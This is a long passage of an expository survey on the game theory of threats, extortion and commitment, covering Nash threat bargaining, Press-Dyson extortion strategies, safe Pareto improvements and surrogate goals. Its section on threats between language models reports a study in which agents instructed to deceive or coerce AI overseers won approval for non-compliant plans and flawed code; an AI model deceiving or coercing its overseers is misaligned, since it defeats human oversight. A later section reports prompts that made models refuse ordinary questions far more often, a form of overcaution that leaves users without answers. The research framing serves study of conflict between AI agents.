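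An agent that can rewrite its goals could evade this test. Suppose B changes its goals so that destroying other people's money is worth 3 to it, and binds itself to stop if paid. It would now destroy A's 10 even if threats were impossible, so its demand looks like a warning. The comparison therefore has to start before B changed its goals, to establish whether B would have made that change if nobody could be threatened. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out a related difficulty: once two parties have bargained, the default never happens, and their payoffs alone may not reveal what it was.

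The definition fits some cases poorly. Suppose a gang takes money from a shopkeeper by threatening to smash the windows, but its presence also keeps away thieves who would have taken more. Most people would call this extortion, but the definition does not cover it because the shopkeeper is better off than if the gang were absent. The definition also treats a rescuer who demands $10,000 from a drowning swimmer as a hard bargainer, a description that anyone who believes in a duty to rescue would find too mild.

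A potential victim can also ask whether it would gain or lose if others expected it to pay. Coffee drinkers gain when shops expect them to pay, because more shops open to serve them, but someone expected to pay extorters loses by attracting more extortion.

### Harm after refusal and restraint after payment

A threat works only if the victim believes that refusing will bring harm and that paying will prevent it. Nash concentrated on the first belief. He wrote that the threatener must "be compelled to carry out his threat", since it would not normally want to (quoted by the game theorist Eric van Damme in the seminar *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994). In Nash's model, an umpire enforces such commitments.

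The second belief matters just as much. Let *h* be the chance that A loses its 10 after refusing, and *r* the chance that it loses whatever it has left after paying, perhaps because B comes back for more. A does better to pay an amount *d* if

(10 − *d*)(1 − *r*) > 10(1 − *h*),

so B can demand anything up to 10(*h* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). If *h* is 0.6 and B always keeps its word after payment, B can demand almost 6. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it will take the rest, the limit falls to about 4.3. If that chance reaches 60 per cent, A has no reason to pay anything. But if harm is certain after a refusal, A will pay for even a slim chance of being spared.

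A rule that destroys A's money if, and only if, A refuses B's demand would assure A that B will carry out the threat after a refusal and won't if A complies. It is harder for B to prove that it won't act after A complies if B has stolen a secret, because B may have kept a copy. The hardware that lets an honest buyer prove it has forgotten a formula could also let a blackmailer prove it has kept no copy, if the secret had never left the hardware.

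### Threats that change a settlement without being carried out

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which the players can choose their threats. Each player first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree. They then negotiate, each knowing the other's threat. Both do better by agreeing, so neither threat is carried out, but the threats still influence the settlement because they determine what each player would get without one.

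If the players can pay each other, they choose the actions with the largest total payoff, *s*, and divide the gain over the disagreement outcome equally. If the threats would give them π₁ and π₂, player 1 receives

*s*/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/2.

Player 1 therefore wants a threat that makes π₁ − π₂ as large as possible, even if it also lowers π₁.

When B demands part of A's 10, *s* is 10. If B makes no threat, the disagreement outcome is 10 for A and 0 for B, and B receives nothing. If B threatens to destroy the money at a cost of 2 to itself, the disagreement outcome is 0 for A and −2 for B, and B receives 5 − 1 = 4. A higher cost would reduce this amount, even though B never pays it. B would receive 2 if destruction cost it 6, and nothing if it cost 10.

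A can reduce the payment by preparing its own threat. If A could inflict a loss of 5 on B at a cost of 1, disagreement would leave A with −1 and B with −7, and the payment would fall from 4 to 2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give another example.

| Player 1's payoff first | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can commit, player 1 chooses Up, player 2 chooses Left, and they get 1 and 5. Down is always worse for player 1 than Up, but threatening to choose it raises player 1's payoff minus player 2's (π₁ − π₂) from −4 to 0. They then settle on 3 each, with player 2 paying player 1 2 units. If Down reduced player 1's payoff by a further 1 whenever player 2 chose Left, player 1 would get only 2.5 from the settlement. Kohlberg and Neyman use the same method to value a public official's power to grant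 building permits.

The formula also applies to peaceful bargains. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who can each work at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, split the customers equally and earn $300 and $100. If the first instead pays the second $160 to work at the airport, the first ends up with $440 and the second with $240. Each vendor's threat is to go to the beach, which they would do anyway without a deal, and both gain from the deal.

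An arbitrator who used this formula would reward agents for finding ways to harm others with little loss to themselves. A player would gain half a unit in the settlement for each additional unit of damage it could inflict without loss to itself. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, suggests bargaining rules that give threats less influence, but presents the problem as open. Parties that meet repeatedly may have less need for Nash's umpire. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts.

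### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered policies that let one player claim an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. That player needs to remember only the last round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it can ensure that its average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its opponent's. Press and Dyson call this ratio the extortion factor.

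Here is one policy with a factor of 3.

| Last round | X's gain over 1, minus three times Y's | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| **X cooperated, Y defected** | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| **X defected, Y cooperated** | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants, but a simpler argument also explains it. If X's last move counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, then in every row the chance that X cooperates next equals that number plus 1/26 of the middle column. For example, after both have cooperated, it is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so the amounts added must average zero over a long game. The middle column must therefore average zero too, whatever Y does.

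Y does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives Y an average of 1.91 and X an average of 3.73. Raising the extortion factor increases X's average, but by less and less. At a factor of 5, the averages are 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. As the factor grows without limit, X's average approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, so Y has almost no reason to cooperate.

This may be only hard bargaining under the definition of extortion given earlier, because Y still gets more than it would if both players always defected. Y counts as a victim only if the baseline is mutual cooperation, which could have earned each player 3.

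The policy works well against an opponent that adapts without considering why X behaves as it does. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score against an X with a factor of 5. Y ended up giving X the maximum in every run, though they did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory than X's would not help Y, because any policy that uses one gives the same scores as some policy with only X's memory.

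If Y refuses to adapt and keeps defecting, both get 1 per round. That is 0.91 less for Y and 2.73 less for X than if Y adapted, so Y might hope that X will relent. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum, in which X proposes an unfair division and Y accepts or rejects it. But if X has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, its inattention makes its commitment credible, and Y's resistance achieves nothing.

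Two extorters playing each other both end up with 1. Each requires its own gain over 1 to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. Tit for tat, which keeps the two scores equal, also holds an extorter to 1, though the extorter could get 3 by switching to cooperation. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that tit for tat is also an efficient defence when the players take turns.

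Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. The preprint *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated half as often with extorters as with generous players, so the generous players earned more. It suggests that the participants may not have had enough time to learn. The published version, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reports that extortion did better than generosity when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may give in more readily to a machine because doing so is less humiliating, or because protest is more obviously useless.

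A learning agent could discover extortion by trial and error. If it tried one factor at a time and waited for its opponent to adapt, it would earn 3 at a factor of 1, 3.73 at 3 and 3.94 at 5, so it would keep raising the factor. It would have to change its own policy more slowly than its opponent learned. If both sides can choose between extorting at a factor of 3 and adapting, and two adapting players manage to cooperate, the choice has the structure of Chicken:

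| X's payoff first | Y adapts | Y extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **X adapts** | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **X extorts** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

Mutual extortion could also lead to cooperation if both players keep learning. Every outcome except mutual defection raises their combined payoff above 2, and an extorter with a factor of 3 leaves its opponent a quarter of the increase. Each player therefore gains by being the first to start cooperating again, though the other gains more. If both start cooperating again, neither is a strict extorter any longer.

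Press and Dyson describe another option for two players who both understand these policies. Each can fix the other's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, so they can agree to set both at 3. Neither can then gain by defecting, because the other player sets its score.

More recent work looks for policies that do well against many opponents. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" policies that can foster fairness against extorters. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* uses learning agents to search a much larger set of policies. The search found a policy based on reciprocity over the last two rounds that scored well against a wide range of opponents and increased cooperation in evolving populations.

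### Binding oneself to refuse

B gains 5 from a victim who pays and loses 2 by carrying out its threat against one who refuses. It therefore profits from threatening people at random only if more than two in seven will pay. If B can see who has bound themselves to refuse, it will not threaten them.

Refusal works less well when B cannot tell who would refuse. Suppose 60 per cent of potential victims would. B gains 0.8 on average from each threat, so it threatens everybody. Those who pay keep 5 and those who refuse lose everything. If 75 per cent would refuse, B would lose 0.25 on average from each threat and would threaten nobody. Those who would have paid would then be as safe as those who would have refused, so each person has reason to let others be the ones who refuse.

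Refusal can also fail if the threatener commits without checking whether the target will pay, or wants to do the harm anyway. Suppose some threateners are careful and threaten only those who will pay, while others threaten everyone and always carry out their threats. A target who pays loses 5 to either kind, while one who refuses loses nothing to the careful threateners and 10 to the others. Refusing is therefore better on average only if fewer than half of the threateners threaten everyone.

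The order in which the parties commit also matters. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, studied irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. They begin with the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack if the enemy knows what it says. But suppose the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letter orders retaliation, and its spies will read the letter. The prime minister must then choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country without a deterrent.

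Landis and Schwartzbach's simplest game resembles B's demand for A's money. One player owns a coin, and the other can destroy them both if the owner keeps it. Whoever commits first ends up with the coin. The game is therefore not what they call Stackelberg resilient, meaning that adding commitments, in any order, leaves a game's equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

Landis and Schwartzbach also examined two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Only one is resilient to commitment attacks. In the other, the seller can commit to a program that forces the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive and so lose its deposit. Designers can check efficiently for such attacks in two-player games where the players see every move, but the problem is intractable in general. The results also imply that once an agent has a successful attack, nobody can undo it by adding a commitment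 at the end, so a refusal policy has to come early.

Finally, an agent can mistake trade for extortion. Suppose it receives 95 honest offers a year, worth 4 each, and 5 threats that would each cost it 5 if it paid. If refusing stopped every threat, the agent would save 25, but it would lose 28 by wrongly refusing just 7 of the honest offers. It can also mistake a warning for extortion. If A treats the builder's offer as extortion and refuses to pay, the builder puts up the tower and A loses 10 instead of 5. Extorters benefit from making their threats look like trade or warnings, and an agent that allows many exceptions encourages them to do so.

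### When one side can simulate the other

A threatener that can run a copy of its victim can find out whether the victim would refuse, and the victim might run a copy of the threatener too. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. It proves that if simulation is subsidised, the simulator always uses it and the simulated player becomes the Stackelberg leader.

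Being predictable can therefore be an advantage. In the following game, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does.

| Row player's payoff first | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left and the row player chooses Down, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player can simulate for free, there is also an equilibrium in which the column player chooses Right, the row player foresees this and chooses Up, and the payoffs are reversed. If simulation is subsidised, the better outcome for the row player disappears. An agent can thus end up worse off because it is able to predict its opponent's choice, even when simulation is free and optional.

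The outcome of B's demand for 5 therefore depends on which agent can simulate the other. If A simulates B, B can commit to a threat and A will pay. If B simulates A, A can commit to refusing and B will make no threat. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best reply to what it sees, so their model does not cover an agent that can simulate others and has also bound itself to refuse.

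Simulation can also help make promises credible. In one example, a customer considers letting a company's AI manage $100,000. Honest management would earn each side $25,000, but the company could take everything. Without simulation, the customer declines. If the customer can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7 per cent of the time. On average, the customer gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. This works only if the AI cannot tell when it is being simulated and the company runs the same code it showed the customer.

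An agent that others can simulate cannot keep secrets from them. For example, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, but one would then put the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money. The account holder foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the 100.

### Threats between language models

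*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of coercion between AI agents. Earlier tests had shown models resorting to blackmail in hypothetical situations, but had not measured whether the threats worked on other models.

In three of the settings, an agent sought approval from an overseer that was supposed to apply a set of rules. The requests concerned a plan that had to comply with privacy law, code with a security flaw, and a research report that had to follow a method registered in advance. Each gave the overseer grounds for rejection. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. For coercion, they gave it tools that could impose costs on the other agent or increase the risk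 of harm to a named person. The other agent could see these costs, which helped make the threats credible.

The following figures show how many percentage points each method added to the approval rate in the three oversight settings.

| Method | Runs in which the agent used the method as instructed | All runs with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception** | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| **Persuasion** | 17.7 | 18.9 |
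| **Coercion** | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Coercion had no detectable effect in the privacy setting, but in each of the other two, attempting it raised approval by around 30 points. The columns differ largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. The figures may exaggerate the effect of threats, because an agent told to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. After correcting for differences between the runs compared in the first column, the researchers estimated the effect of attempting coercion at about 6 to 9.5 points.

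The overseers rarely behaved as if they were giving in to threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. Almost all of these approvals came either in the overseer's first reply or after the agent had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98 per cent of its runs.

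Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the overseers, or that the arguments may have let them give in to the threats without appearing to. The transcripts cannot show which explanation is right, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

An overseer follows a simple refusal policy if it judges each request as though nobody had threatened it. A model with little of its own at stake loses little by following this policy. The overseer also doesn't have to decide whether a demand is extortion, because it has rules for judging the request itself. Two agents dividing a resource have no such rules.

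In the scheduling negotiations, agents told to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive runs ended with no meeting at all, which cancelled most of the gain. Many negotiations broke down because the coercive agent held out for more after the other offered a compromise. These runs had a lower message limit than the others, so a higher limit might have let some of them reach agreement.

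Deception secured the preferred time in 69.7 per cent of runs, and only 13.4 per cent ended without a meeting. Agents that disregard open threats may still believe false statements, so an attacker could lie about what it has bound itself to do. A target could demand proof of such commitments and ignore bluffs, but proof would make a genuine threat harder to dismiss.

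## Commitments that make conflict less costly

An agent can prove that it will carry out a threat and still fail to get what it wants, because the victim may have committed to refusing. Both sides then lose, as they do when they commit to incompatible demands. Some researchers have therefore looked for commitments that reduce the harm when bargaining fails without changing either side's demands.

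### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is one that an agent adds to draw threats away from what it originally cares about. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening murder. Alice then adds a goal she cares about intensely, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make such a sphere, and Alice will take this as seriously as a threat to her life. If she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice is still alive.

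Bob needs a reason to aim at the sphere. In the earlier example, B demands 5 of A's 10 and would lose 2 by destroying the money. Suppose A's agent gives in to four out of five such threats, and B cannot tell in advance which one it will refuse. A now makes its agent dislike B burning 1.9 of B's own money as much as it dislikes losing A's 10.

| B's threat | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
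| **Destroy A's 10, at a cost of 2** | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 |
| **Burn 1.9 of its own money** | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1.9 = 3.62 |

B does very slightly better by threatening to burn its own money, and A gains 2 on average, but A still pays four times in five. As Baumann acknowledged, a surrogate goal only removes the harm that follows when extortion fails, and doesn't stop extortion from succeeding.

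The agent must also give in exactly as often as before. If it noticed that burnt money does A no harm and refused three times in five, B's average would fall to 0.86, and B would go back to threatening A's 10. Baumann added that threateners might punish an agent for making itself a less rewarding target, by targeting its original goals. If the agent instead always gave in, A would keep only 5, and new threateners would appear, because someone who would lose 25 by carrying out a threat gains 5 by threatening an agent that always gives in, but loses 1 on average by threatening one that gives in four times in five.

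Baumann called this requirement threatener-neutrality. It is difficult to meet because platinum may become cheaper, and because murder is illegal while making platinum spheres is not. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines the further difficulty that threateners may know more than the target about how each threat would harm them, for instance through damage to their reputation or the reactions of third parties. One threatener may slightly prefer to target the surrogate goal while another still prefers to target the original.

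The added goal should concern something so rare that it never affects the agent's ordinary decisions. Alternatively, the agent could care about it only when somebody uses it in a threat, but then it would have to distinguish threats from trade. Bob might raise the stakes by threatening both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, so Baumann suggested that Alice should consider larger spheres worse, which would let Bob raise the stakes with platinum alone.

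Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks the sphere is a ruse, he will threaten her life, and she will respond as she would have without the change. Once Alice has changed, she has reason to hide her new goal, because Bob can exploit it, so it is easier to announce the change before she makes it. She also has reason to delete the goal, or to protect the sphere with another surrogate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this instability to be a fatal flaw. Baumann thought that Alice could avoid it by also caring about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of treating threats against the sphere as serious.

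### Playing a better game of the same structure

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) studied in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In their setting, players hand a game to representatives whose skill they trust. By default, each player would tell its representative to play as well as it can. The players could instead agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value the outcomes differently. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone.

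The last condition matters because players often disagree about how a game would have gone. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, or may claim to expect it to get a better deal. A safe Pareto improvement does not require them to agree on this.

It does require some assumptions about how different games are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, state two:

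- Players never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the others do. Removing it does not change how they play.
- Players play games of identical structure in the same way. Two games have identical structure if their actions match one to one, and each player's payoffs in one game equal its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

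Rescaling payoffs in this way, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes the numbers but not the comparisons that guide a player's choice.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede.

| Player 1's payoff first | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
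|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it will never concede without a payment, even though conceding produces the largest total, 8. It could concede in return for a payment of 4, but if each player expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 from the original game, and no division of 8 gives both of them 5.

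The players can agree to play a token game instead. Each privately writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words matter only because the players have committed in advance to act on them. If either paper says "Swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 3, 4 or 5 from player 1, depending on the papers. If both say "Dare", a lottery makes both players really dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

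| Player 1's payoff first | Player 2 writes "Dare" | Player 2 writes "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Leaving out the unused option of conceding, each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the token game. In both games, a player does better by daring if the chance that the other will dare is less than one in six, so neither player has a reason to be bolder in the token game. If each puts that chance at one in ten, both dare, and each gets −2 in the token game instead of −9 in the original.

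The clash has to remain harmful to both players. If they went further and agreed to split the 8 equally whenever both wrote "Dare", a player would get 5 by writing "Dare" against "Swerve" and 4 by writing it against "Dare". Writing "Swerve" would bring only 4 and 3 in the same two cases. Both would therefore write "Dare" and get 4, which is worse for a player who would have won 5 in the original game.

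The assumption that players will play games of identical structure the same way is more reliable for software than for people. If the payoffs are sums of money, a player who swerves alone ends up 4 behind the other player in the original game but only 2 behind in the token game. Students like those in the Berlin experiment, who seemed willing to lose money to avoid falling behind, might well play the two games differently.

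### Promises that others can check afterwards

Token games come from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), which studies promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. Changing a representative's goals is convincing only if others can see how it makes decisions. That is impossible if the decision-maker is a government, but anyone can see whether a country has sent its navy. Courts can enforce promises that can be checked this way, and a player that breaks one can lose its reputation.

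In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. If only one sends its navy to claim the disputed part, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 2 each, and if both do, they fight and get −10 each. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, but international outrage makes that a dominated action. But if both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1, a larger total than in any outcome they would reach by default.

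The countries can therefore play a token game in which each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. When one token beats the other, they need average payoffs of 5 and 2. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of 8 and −1 and a one-third chance of the reverse achieves this without payments between them. The payoff from a clash rises from −10 to −4, which they can produce by fighting half the time and sharing control otherwise. The paper gives −5.5 for the clash, but that figure does not fit its formula.

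In the original game, countries that clash send their navies at the same time, so they have no chance to cancel the war first. In the token game they do have that chance. Once both have played "navy" tokens and the lottery has selected war, both would gladly cancel it. If they expect to cancel it, a clash does them no harm, and both have reason to be aggressive. As with other contracts that the parties can renegotiate, somebody else must be able to hold them to the agreement.

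Sauerberg and Oesterheld also examined two other kinds of checkable promise. One is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In the other, players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to a response that depends on it. If all players can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever the game, without its dominated actions, contains an outcome that the players could jointly improve on.

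### How often improvements exist

The 2026 paper adds further commitments to token games. If the players can pay each other, an improvement exists whenever no outcome they might reach by default maximises their total payoff. An improvement can exist in other games too, but it may then benefit only one player. For example, suppose there is no option to concede and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for being the only one to dare. A token game can raise player 1's payoffs of −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6, while player 2's payoffs stay the same.

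The players can also commit to burn some of their own payoff. A token game must reproduce the structure of the original game, including its bad outcomes, so burning payoff to recreate those outcomes sometimes makes an improvement possible. But in two-player games where token games without burning offer no improvement, burning can help only one player.

A more inventive scheme brings in an outside buyer. In Chicken without the option to concede, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except mutual daring, where they total −18. The players write their tokens, then always choose an outcome with a total of 6 and make payments so that each ends up with what the tokens would have brought in the original game. If both wrote "Dare", they give the surplus of 24 to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. In the mixed equilibrium, both dare once in 36 games, so the right is worth 24/36,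 or two-thirds, and the players share that price. The players still lose as much as before when both write "Dare", but the surplus goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed.

The outsider would gain 24 from a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the outsider cannot influence the players. They also propose holding the price in escrow so that the players cannot use it to infer how likely a clash is.

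To find out how common improvements are, they generated two-player games with random payoffs, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A single agreed outcome** | 7.5% | 0% |
| **New goals for representatives** | 6.4% | 0% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 1.0% |
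| **Token game with burning** | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make a large difference, but in most of these games they help only one player, so the other has no particular reason to take part. The players could also make payments of any size without loss. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would work.

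### Programs with a fallback

In a program game, players can write the improvement into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes programs that renegotiate. Each has a default program, which makes the player's usual demand, and a proposal for what to do if the two defaults clash. If the opponent has no such proposal, the program runs its default. Otherwise, it works out what the two defaults would do together. If that result is wasteful and both proposals specify the same improvement, the programs carry out that improvement. If not, the default result stands.

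Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. The first user values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second user values them the other way round. Both value slot 3 at 1 and not meeting at 0. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, the users don't meet and both get 0. If both assistants have named slot 3 as the fallback for this case, each user gets 1.

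Similarly, instead of fighting over territory, two countries could agree to a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the earlier example where country 2 is strong, the lottery gives the countries 30 and 70 on average, while war gives them 20 and 60.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player does what seems best given its beliefs about the other's program, and that those beliefs may be wrong. The folk theorem instead assumes that the players have settled on an equilibrium. They proved that a player never expects to lose by adding a renegotiation proposal to its program, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. This condition means that if the two programs cannot agree on a fallback, the other program must treat the player's program just as it would have treated the default program without the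 proposal.

The two programs may still name different fallbacks, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list all the fallbacks it would accept and adjust the list after reading the other program. The first user's assistant can list every outcome that gives the second user 1 and its own user at least 1. This is safe because the second user would get 1 even by conceding completely. If the second user's assistant does the same, the lists overlap at the outcome that gives each user 1.

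This method guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In Chicken without the option to concede, that payoff is 1, so each player gets 1 from a clash instead of −9. But when two players divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree, an efficient division can leave a player with nothing, so the guarantee adds nothing. The method limits the damage from wars and executed threats but does not help bargainers who merely walk away. The researchers showed that players do not always have reason to agree to anything better than this minimum.

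The stronger guarantee requires each player to be certain that if it adds these fallbacks to its list, the other will either leave its own list unchanged or only add fallbacks of the same kind. The theory also assumes that both players submit their programs at the same time, know all the payoffs and can read each other's code exactly.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. If the owner refuses, the company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours in one version, and to burn the same sum of its own money in the other.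 The surrogate goal was to prevent money from being burned, and a model with that goal should give in to both threats equally often.

The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer burning threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a text contained a burning threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten text.
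- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the final decision is not told that the real threat was harmless, so it has no reason to treat the threat less seriously.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario. They measured the squared difference between how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to burning threats and how often it had given in to ordinary threats without the goal. Fine-tuning matched these rates most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also barely changed responses to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own earlier answers than with answers from the more capable GPT-4.

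A model that cares about burning money might start preventing it everywhere. To test for this, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they did not. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked for its opinions. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on such tests.

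The models also needed help responding sensibly to threats even without a surrogate goal. Some never gave in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers wrote instructions to correct both tendencies. The only model they fine-tuned was GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the ranking of the methods may no longer hold.

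The tests covered only the target's side. No threatener had to choose a threat or decide whether to believe that the target had changed. The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer an attack on its reputation with its own advertisements, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. The three-step procedure is also software around the model, so a threatener would need proof that it was still running.

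### Would cheaper conflict invite higher demands?

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and bargainers with a fallback might do the same. In Chicken, suppose the fallback guarantees each player 1 if both dare. A player then gets 5 by daring or 3 by swerving if the other swerves, and 1 either way if the other dares. Daring is never worse than swerving, so two players who would both have swerved and got 3 may now both dare and get 1.

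To address this problem, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, proposes in a research agenda that an agent offer a fallback only to a counterpart whose demands are no higher than they would have been otherwise. The Center has not settled what "otherwise" should mean. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart accepts fallbacks, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not. The agent does not punish the counterpart for accepting fallbacks, but the prospect of one has still raised its demand. The Center also reports a fault in the method that DiGiovanni and colleagues use for their stronger guarantee. The method offers the fallback to anybody who runs the same kind of program, so a counterpart risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. The Center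 expects that a conditional offer would fix this, but has yet to confirm it formally.

A conditional offer requires each side to check what the other would have demanded in circumstances that never arose, which is feasible for short programs but hard for large models. A surrogate goal may be easier to check. An agent that really dislikes the platinum sphere as much as death has no reason to take extra risks, so others need only verify its goals. But the agent has to adopt the surrogate goal before it decides how hard to bargain. If it sets its demands first, it may demand more because it knows that any threat its successor provokes will be harmless.

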